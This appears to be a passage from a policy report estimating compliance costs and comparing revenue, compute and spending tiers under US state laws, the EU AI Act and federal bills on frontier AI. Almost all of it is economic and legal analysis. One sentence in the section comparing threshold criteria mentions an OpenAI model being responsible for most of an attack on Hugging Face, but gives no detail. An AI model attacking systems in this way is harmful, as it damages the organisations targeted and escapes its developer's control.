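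Rinehart presents his estimates as evidence that supporters of AI safety laws play down the cost of compliance. But he equates the first-year work with about one full-time employee. For a company that earns $500 million, even the highest figure in the table is 0.11% of revenue.

The hourly rate affects the estimate almost as much as the number of hours. For one of California's privacy rules, economists working for the state assumed 120 hours of work per business at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. Rinehart points out that a business hiring a cybersecurity consultant at $148 an hour would pay $17,760 for the same work. Frontier developers compete for some of the most expensive technical staff in the world, so the $200 an hour used here may be too low.

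Any price for an Illinois audit is a guess because the duty doesn't begin until 2028. A team of six working for three months would spend about 2,900 hours and cost around $580,000, or roughly 0.12% of a company's revenue if it earns $500 million. That cost is slightly above the highest estimate of first-year compliance costs under the RAISE Act, and the audit must be repeated every year.

### Compliance compared with the cost of training

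A training run's cost can be estimated from three numbers:

cost = operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per hour) × price per chip-hour

If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. A run of 10^25 operations costs $14 million. At $3 an hour, the costs rise to $208 million and $21 million.

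The start-up's $2 million compliance budget is 1.4% of the cost of the larger run and 14% of the cost of the smaller one. The same budget would be 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 10% for one that earns $20 million. A developer that can pay for a run of 10^26 operations can usually find another $2 million, but that expense might prevent a developer just above the European threshold from hiring ten more engineers.

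These percentages exaggerate the burden because a developer buys much more computing than its final run uses. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) assumes that in 2025 and 2026 about 40% of all AI computing goes into training models for release. The rest goes into experiments and running finished models. If one developer's spending followed that split, a $14 million run would be part of a $35 million computing budget, and $2 million in compliance costs would equal about 6% of that budget. A start-up with few customers may spend less on running its models, so its percentage would be higher.

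Compliance will become a larger share of training costs if computing keeps getting cheaper. Kumar and Manning use a forecast in which AI chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If a chip still rented for $2 an hour after three years of such gains, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $31 million and one of 10^25 only $3 million. Compliance costs of $2 million would then equal 6% of the cost of the larger run and 65% of the cost of the smaller one. Newer chips will probably rent for more, so compliance's share should rise more slowly than this.

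Cheaper computing also brings more models above the thresholds. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26 in April 2025. For the end of 2028, their median forecasts are 165 models above 10^25 (90% range 103–306) and 81 above 10^26 (45–148). The number of regulated developers will be much smaller, because one company may release many models. Some of the models may also never be sold in Europe or the United States. Even so, the newly regulated developers will probably include companies with less money than today's leaders.

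### What duplicate reporting adds

Lawyers disagree about whether the California, New York and Illinois laws amount to one set of rules or several. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common model emerging because Illinois follows the other two states so closely. Crowell & Moring go further and say the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard. But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as an addition to "an emerging patchwork".

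The first description fits most of the work better, because one set of documents can serve all three states. The states' requirements differ mainly in deadlines, recipients, registration and the Illinois audit.

Suppose a large developer reports two incidents a year and spends five hours adapting each report for each of two additional states, plus ten hours per state adapting each quarterly summary of internal risks. That makes 20 hours for incidents and 80 for summaries, or $20,000 a year at $200 an hour. Even if the true figure were five times as high, it would be only 0.02% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

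The regulators' fees could cost far more than the duplicate paperwork. If eight developers split the budget of New York's office equally, each would owe $1.3 million a year, 65 times the $20,000 for duplicate paperwork. If ten states each set up an office with the same budget and divided the cost the same way, each developer would owe $13 million a year. That would be 2.2% of revenue for a company earning $600 million and 0.02% for one earning $60 billion.

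More states may well follow. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would require published safety protocols, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The bill will add little work if Utah copies the existing definitions and accepts the same documents. A state with its own definition of a frontier model or a reportable incident would add more, because a developer's lawyers would have to analyse each event again.

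Federal law may not remove the duplication. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), a summary that Representative Trahan released on 19 November changes the FRONTIER Act bill's bar on new state obligations into a minimum standard, so state laws that protect the public more than the bill does would remain in force. Developers would then answer to a federal regulator as well as the stricter states.

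A simpler remedy is for the states to agree on one incident form and one schedule for summaries, and to accept a filing made in any one of them. New York and Illinois could keep their 72-hour deadline, since a developer that meets it also meets California's 15-day deadline. The states could do this without Congress, and each could still investigate on its own.

### The $600 billion estimate

The largest figure in the debate comes from CCIA, which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates how much the federal government would gain through 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws, not how much developers spend on compliance. It also covers state AI regulation in general, including 131 laws enacted in 2025, nearly all of which are unrelated to training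 compute.

About $39 billion of the total comes from cheaper procurement. CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. It assumes that uniform rules would increase contractors' use of AI by 20%, and that AI makes workers 15% more productive. Multiplying the two gives a 3% productivity gain, or $39 billion of the $1.3 trillion. The estimate depends on contractors passing all their savings on to the government.

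The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts with a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035. It then assumes that the federal government collects 17.3% of each year's additional output in taxes. The calculation wrongly credits federal pre-emption with the entire gain from AI, as if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force.

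CCIA's own procurement estimate contradicts that assumption. If uniform rules increase AI use by 20%, only a sixth of the resulting total is due to pre-emption, and the rest would have happened anyway. Applying the same share to the tax estimate reduces it from $561 billion to about $94 billion. Even that would overstate the cost of the frontier laws, because they are a small part of the state laws in question and don't regulate ordinary businesses that use AI.

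The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. In another version, Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, arrived at savings of up to $269 billion. His procurement figure was higher than in the $600 billion version, at $65 billion, but his maximum for tax revenue was lower, at $204 billion.

Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, says that California's privacy and cybersecurity rules will cost the state's small businesses nearly $16,000 a year each, and gives the example of a coffee shop owner who thinks twice about using AI. Those rules are separate from the frontier AI laws, none of which would require that owner to file anything.

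### Whether the laws entrench large developers

Critics of AI regulation often say that it protects the largest companies, which can spread fixed costs over more revenue. In the imaginary example above, compliance takes 10% of the start-up's revenue and 0.25% of the large developer's. The start-up then has less to spend on research and may attract fewer investors. The costs may also deter people from founding new AI companies.

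The size of this effect depends on which companies have to comply. When the Department of Commerce proposed its federal reporting rule, it concluded that the rule would not significantly affect any small company. Under the official standard it used, companies in this field counted as small if their revenue was no more than $47 million. The department thought such companies rarely had access to enough computing power to reach 10^26 operations. In May 2026, the only models on Epoch's list above that threshold belonged to xAI and OpenAI.

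Even if a small company crossed the threshold, American state laws would require little of it. The start-up with $20 million in revenue would have to produce only a short release report and any incident reports. If these took 100 hours a year, they would cost $20,000, or 0.1% of revenue, instead of the 10% in the table.

A developer's compliance costs rise when its revenue passes $500 million. Three compliance employees, an Illinois audit and an equal share of New York's costs would add about $2.5 million a year, or 0.5% of revenue at that level. This is a real expense, but a poor reason for a company to limit its growth. Its larger rivals would also face these costs, though the burden on them would be lighter.

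The industry's objections to SB 53 don't fit the entrenchment argument well. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet complained that the revenue threshold left out small developers whose models might be dangerous. They wanted the law to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. That might protect the public better, but it would place the heavier duties on some small companies. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argued in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. This is a better argument against laws that apply to every company using AI than against laws that exempt most small developers from the expensive duties.

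Anthropic backed SB 53, and Crowell & Moring report that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois act. A large developer may support such a law because it already does what the law requires, because it wants its rivals to do the same, or because it believes the law will make people safer. Its support is therefore not proof, as some assume, that it expects the law to hurt competitors. Anthropic gave the second reason in its letter, saying that without SB 53 developers could have growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete, and that the law would create "a level playing field".

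Anthropic also praised the exemptions for smaller companies, which suggests it was not trying to use the law to keep them out. Its support is still consistent with wanting to burden rivals of its own size. Other large developers disagreed with Anthropic, and OpenAI, Meta and Google had lobbied against SB 53. The text of the laws is better evidence of who will bear the costs than the companies' positions are.

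The entrenchment argument is stronger in Europe. The threshold there is ten times lower, and a start-up that crosses it has most of the same duties as Google. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at the prices above. Kumar and Manning name Mistral, xAI and Inflection among the relative newcomers that have joined established companies in training the largest models. Newcomers like these could face the Code's full process before they have much revenue. The Code reduces the work for smaller companies, but they still need evaluators and security staff.

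Studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, show that regulation can have large effects on smaller companies. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019 and found that the GDPR caused about a third of apps to leave the store and that the number of new apps fell by half. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied the outside technology vendors that websites use for tasks such as placing advertisements or measuring traffic. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, websites used 15% fewer of these vendors. They were more likely to drop small ones, and market concentration rose by 17%. Both effects had faded overall by the end of 2018, but they lasted longer among advertising vendors.

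The AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models are unlikely to have effects on that scale. The GDPR applies even to a student who publishes a free app, while a developer that can afford a run of 10^25 operations has already raised millions of dollars. The GDPR also limits what companies may do with personal data, so some apps and vendors may have disappeared because they depended on that data rather than because of fixed compliance costs. The studies still suggest that regulators should watch for companies that never enter the market, since a count of compliant developers would miss them.

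Regulators could replace much of this guesswork by asking developers how much work compliance takes. The AI Office could invite each provider to state in its Model Report how many staff hours and how much outside help the assessment required, and how much of that work it would have done without the Act. Developers might exaggerate, but the AI Office could compare their answers and publish averages for small and large companies. California's Department of Technology could collect the same figures for its yearly review of who should count as a large developer.

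## Tiers by revenue, model and risk

In the American states, most of a company's compliance costs depend on whether it counts as a large developer. A tiered law usually has two tests, one for whether it covers a developer and another for how much that developer must do. California's SB 53 uses training compute for the first test and revenue for the second. It therefore places no duties on a retailer with $50 billion in revenue but no frontier model, and only the lighter duties on a laboratory that has a frontier model but no revenue.

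The EU counts operations for both purposes, with a lower threshold of about 10^23 and a higher one of 10^25. The federal FRONTIER Act bill adds a developer's spending on AI to its revenue.

### How the revenue line reached $500 million

California's vetoed SB 1047 had no revenue test and put the same main duties on every developer whose model met its compute and training-cost thresholds. SB 53 introduced the lighter tier for smaller companies. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue cutoff at $100 million, but legislators raised it to $500 million as one of several concessions to opponents.

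That concession moved every frontier developer with revenue between $100 million and $500 million into the light tier. Cost is a weak justification for it, since three compliance employees at $200,000 each would cost a company with $300 million in revenue 0.2% of that revenue. The higher revenue threshold is easier to defend as a way to start with a few well-known companies while officials learn to read a safety framework.

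The New York legislature's June 2025 version of the RAISE Act defined a large developer by the computing costs of its frontier models, with a threshold of $100 million. Later amendments replaced this with California's revenue test. Illinois adopted the same test, as did a Utah bill, HB 286, described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Utah bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House, evidently not satisfied by the exemption for small developers, wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

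### Europe's reliefs for small firms

At 10^25 operations, a provider in the EU takes on every duty for systemic-risk models at once, because the AI Act has no tier between those duties and the basic ones on documentation and copyright. If a start-up trains one model with 9 × 10^24 operations and the next with 1.1 × 10^25, it must also run evaluations, adopt a safety framework, report incidents and meet security requirements for the second model.

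The Code of Practice makes compliance easier for small and medium-sized companies and for "small mid-caps", the EU's term for slightly larger firms. A small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Companies of these sizes may include less detail in a Model Report, use simpler internal governance and ask the AI Office for help in finding evaluators. They still have to assess the same risks and protect their model weights against the same attackers. The Code sensibly reduces mainly their administrative work and keeps most of the safety work.

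The size limits are less sensible. A firm can qualify as a small mid-cap on turnover alone, so an independent laboratory with 300 employees, no sales and €2 billion from investors would qualify. It could easily afford a more detailed report.

The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, probably does little for these developers. The Commission's proposal extended to small mid-caps some concessions that small and medium-sized companies already had, including simpler technical documentation and lower limits on fines. But those concessions mostly concern AI systems, such as recruitment software, rather than the models underneath. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own model could benefit as the system's provider, but apparently not if it only trains the model and supplies it to others.

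### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Under the bill introduced in July 2026, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text of the bill, sets two further tiers, each with a revenue test and a spending test that a developer must both meet:

| Tier | Revenue over the past 36 months | Spending on AI development over the past 36 months | Main duties |
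|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Release report, incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Adds a framework, registration and a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Adds a licensed verifier |

The revenue minimum for the large tier averages less than $17 million a year, so spending mostly determines which developers fall into it. A developer's revenue and spending both include those of its affiliates.

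Even the lowest tier would require more than the American states require of small developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, every frontier developer's release report would cover the model's capabilities and risk assessments, whereas a small developer in California can leave both out. Every frontier developer would also have to report the theft of model weights, even if it injured nobody.

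The sponsors settled on these tests fairly late. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), their June 2026 discussion draft set a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue and would have sent licensed auditors to every company above it twice a year. The July bill keeps licensed auditors only for the very largest developers and changes who has to hire an ordinary auditor. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $700 million in development spending over three years would have been a large developer under the June draft but isn't one under the July bill. A company with $80 million in annual revenue and $1.5 billion in development spending over three years is a large developer only under the July bill.

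Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, defends the spending test in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He says "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", and that tying coverage to large research investments leaves smaller innovators free to build. The definition of spending includes security and evaluation, so a company that has spent $990 million could enter the large tier by adding a $10 million security programme. Congress could fix this by excluding safety work from the total.

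Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico's coverage, reports that the revised bill would let more protective state laws survive, expand incident reporting, and add audit and disclosure duties for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop further AI with little human involvement. These new duties depend on what a developer does, so they could apply to a company because of how it carries out its research as well as how much it earns. The revised text had not appeared by the end of November, so it is unclear which tiers would have these duties. Neither Lau and colleagues nor Broadband Breakfast mentions any change to the revenue and spending tests. Obernolte, the bill's Republican lead sponsor, had not signed on to the revisions. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before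 its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Three developers under each design

The table applies these designs to three imagined developers, identified by their revenue in the previous calendar year. Over the past 36 months, the $20 billion company has spent $30 billion on AI development, the $2 billion company $3 billion and the $80 million company $1.5 billion. The $80 million company has 200 employees and no large parent company. The table also includes another federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down a system if it cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and earned at least $500 million in the previous year.

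| Law or bill | $20 billion in revenue, 5 × 10^26 operations | $80 million in revenue, 1.2 × 10^26 operations | $2 billion in revenue, 3 × 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Full tier | Light tier | No duties |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Full tier, with a yearly audit | Light tier, without an audit | No duties |
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Full tier | Full tier, with reliefs for smaller firms | Full tier |
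| FRONTIER Act (bill of July 2026) | Very large tier, with a verifier | Large tier, with a yearly audit | No duties |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Covered, if the system itself earned $500 million | Not covered, because it earned too little | Not covered, because training was too cheap |

The designs treat the $20 billion company almost identically but differ on the other two. The $2 billion company has every systemic-risk duty in Europe and none in the United States, because its model used less than a third of the compute needed to trigger the American laws. It could pay for a framework and an audit many times over.

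The $80 million company's model used four times as much compute as the $2 billion company's. In Illinois, the $80 million company must publish a short release report and report any critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need an auditor. The federal bill would require it to have a framework and a yearly audit. If its three-year spending were $900 million instead of $1.5 billion, the federal bill wouldn't require an audit either.

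Three compliance employees and a $580,000 audit would cost the company about $1.2 million a year. That is 1.5% of its revenue but only 0.24% of the $500 million it spends on AI development in an average year. A company that runs at a loss because investors are funding its growth can afford far more than its revenue suggests.

### What each criterion measures

Revenue is a practical measure because companies already calculate it, outside accountants often check it, and regulators need no technical knowledge to read it. It is also a reasonable measure of an established company's resources. But a laboratory that raises $4 billion, spends it training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells nothing falls in California's light tier, whatever the model can do.

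The FRONTIER Act's spending test seems designed to cover such a laboratory, but the laboratory would fall outside the large tier because a company must also have earned more than $50 million. Dropping the revenue test from that tier would be a simple fix, since any company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an audit. The revenue test makes more sense for a company that has spent the billion and is running out of money, but a regulator could handle that rare case by granting extra time.

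The AI Kill Switch Act creates a larger gap by counting only the revenue from a particular system. A model used only in-house earns nothing from customers, and the bill covers only systems offered to others. OpenAI had no plans to release the model responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face.

A threshold based on company valuation would cover a rich laboratory with no sales. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters that use one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies worth at least $1 billion would need Congress to approve their right to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. The proposal is an outline rather than a bill, and it doesn't yet define an AI company. A private company's valuation also depends on what a few investors last agreed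 to pay, and may be a year old.

Compute describes the model better than any of these, since a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations will usually be more capable than one trained by similar methods with 3 × 10^25. But it does not show how much money the developer has left after training or how many people will use the model. Utah's bill dealt with use separately, by requiring large developers to write a child protection plan for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. A user threshold suits harms that grow with the number of users, but it works less well for biological weapons, where one user may be enough to cause the harm.

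Tested capability is the criterion most closely tied to danger. A regulator could reserve the heaviest duties for models that can give serious help with a biological weapon or break into well-defended networks, regardless of their size or owner. But nobody knows a model's tier until someone tests it, so regulators still need a simpler criterion for choosing which models to test. The law must also specify which duties apply during training, when thieves can already steal the untested model.

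Selecting models by compute and then sorting them with a short test could still save a lot of work. Suppose ten small developers each train one model past 10^26 operations, and two of those models are dangerous. If a short test costs $50,000 and full outside testing costs $384,000, testing all ten briefly and the two dangerous models fully would cost about $1.3 million, compared with $3.8 million for fully testing all ten. The saving depends on the short test finding both dangerous models, and a developer that wants to stay in the lighter tier has a reason to test badly. Someone else should therefore run the short test, or at least repeat some of the developers' tests.

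### Jumps, grace periods and moving lines

Under any threshold, two nearly identical companies can face different rules. In California, a frontier developer with $499 million in revenue needs no safety framework, while one with $501 million needs a complete one. The extra expense is modest for a company that size, so few would turn away customers to avoid it.

Staying below a compute line is easier. The $2 billion company could more than triple the size of its next training run, to 9.9 × 10^25 operations, without taking on any duty in the American states, but at 1.01 × 10^26 it would take on all of them. Cutting a planned run by 2% barely changes what the model can do, so a company near the line has a reason to make the cut. That reason should weaken as competitors move well past 10^26, because staying below the line will then mean having a noticeably weaker model. In Europe, the Commission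 can also designate a model that falls just short of the line.

A company can cross a threshold before it is ready to meet the duties that come with it. California's law does not specify a grace period for newly large developers, though a company can see its sales approaching $500 million during the year before its status changes. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer until 90 days after it first becomes large or one year after the law's enactment, whichever is later. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, a company that became large on 1 July 2027 would have until 1 March 2028 to publish its framework. A company that became large on 1 June 2028 would have until 30 August 2028.

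The company must also hire an auditor by the same deadline, which is too early for the auditor to learn much about whether the company follows its framework. A better schedule would require the framework after 90 days and the first audit a year later.

The federal bill handles fast growth better. A developer that earns $450 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 does not enter California's full tier until 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's status can change every month, and the same developer would already be in the large tier in 2026 if it had spent $1 billion. But under the 36-month window, a company whose sales collapse could remain in a tier for up to three years because of old revenue.

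Compute thresholds need revising more often than revenue thresholds, and there are good arguments for both lowering and raising them. The case for lowering them is that better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous ability requires. If that requirement halves every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 will take about 1.3 × 10^25 in 2029. But cheaper chips will also bring many ordinary models above 10^26, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Legislators will tend to prefer a lower threshold if they want to regulate a fixed level of danger, and a higher one if they want to regulate only the few most advanced developers.

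Under the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of progress in algorithms and hardware, but could only raise them. If someone showed that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could help cause a catastrophe, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it. The sponsors may have wanted to assure small developers that a regulator wouldn't gradually extend the law to them. A power to lower the threshold only for models that have shown a specified dangerous ability would be narrower than a general power to lower it, and easier to accept. The European Commission can already adjust the AI Act's compute threshold in either direction.

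The AI Kill Switch Act would set its threshold in dollars instead of operations, so the amount of compute a developer could use before crossing it would rise as computing got cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour, the $100 million threshold pays for about 7 × 10^25 operations. If chips became 1.65 times as efficient each year and rental prices stayed the same, it would pay for about 3 × 10^26 three years later. A developer could therefore avoid the law by waiting until an equally capable model cost less than $100 million to train.

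### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper that frontier AI rules should apply to companies rather than to particular models. Very large spending on AI research and development could trigger them. Much of the risk depends on how a company works. A careless employee with access to the weights, a poorly isolated test environment or an ignored safety team can endanger every model a developer trains.

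A company-based law would also be harder to avoid by changing how a model works. Suppose a developer trains five specialised models with 4 × 10^25 operations each and connects them so that they plan and carry out tasks together. Training them took 2 × 10^26 operations in total, but arguably none of them is a frontier model under SB 53. A law triggered by the developer's spending would cover the whole project, and no one would have to decide what counts as one model.

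The main objection is that small companies can build dangerous models. A spending test would include Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI regardless of head count, but it could miss a later company that built equally capable models for far less money.

A company-based law can also cover too much. A carmaker might spend $2 billion a year on self-driving software that nobody could use to design a pathogen. The American laws avoid this by applying only to companies that develop a frontier model. A law based only on spending would need its own definition of relevant AI work. Companies could also split a project between two businesses that each spend $600 million, which is why SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count affiliates. Those rules might not cover two independent companies that share research results.

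Legislators can regulate both models and the companies that develop them. SB 53 uses the model to identify which developers it covers, then applies its framework to the developer's organisation, including internal governance and in-house use of models. Rules on governance and security mainly concern the company, but duties to test and document must still apply to particular models.

### Which tiers fit which kind of proportionality

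The California report's principle is that obligations should match both risk and resources. In a tiered law, this means that inexpensive duties can apply broadly, but expensive ones should apply only if the model is dangerous or the developer can easily afford them. Existing designs mostly account for either risk or resources, but not both.

Europe's tiers follow the risk more closely. A developer's main duties don't depend on how rich it is, and regulators can respond to dangerous abilities in models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. But a young company with a mediocre model above that threshold may have to do almost as much as Google.

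The tiers in the American state laws depend mainly on the developer's resources. They protect small companies from costs they might struggle to pay, but they also exempt the $80 million company from writing a framework even if its model is the most dangerous in the world. The FRONTIER Act measures resources better because it counts spending, and its emergency orders could apply to a dangerous model in any tier.

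The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports requiring audits for every frontier AI developer. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, argues in the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. The $80 million company could afford a $580,000 audit, which would cost 0.7% of its revenue, but the same audit would cost a laboratory with $5 million in sales nearly 12%. There may also not be enough competent auditors for everyone. A short audit of security and incident reporting would be a reasonable minimum for small developers, with a full audit if tests show that the model is dangerous.

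A developer's safety work should depend on how dangerous its models are, while its resources should determine how much paperwork it files, how long it has to prepare and who pays. The $80 million company would test for the same severe risks as Google but write a shorter report. A public fund could pay for outside testing when a small developer can't. Full tests of ten models a year would cost a little over a third of the $10.4 million that New York has budgeted for its act.
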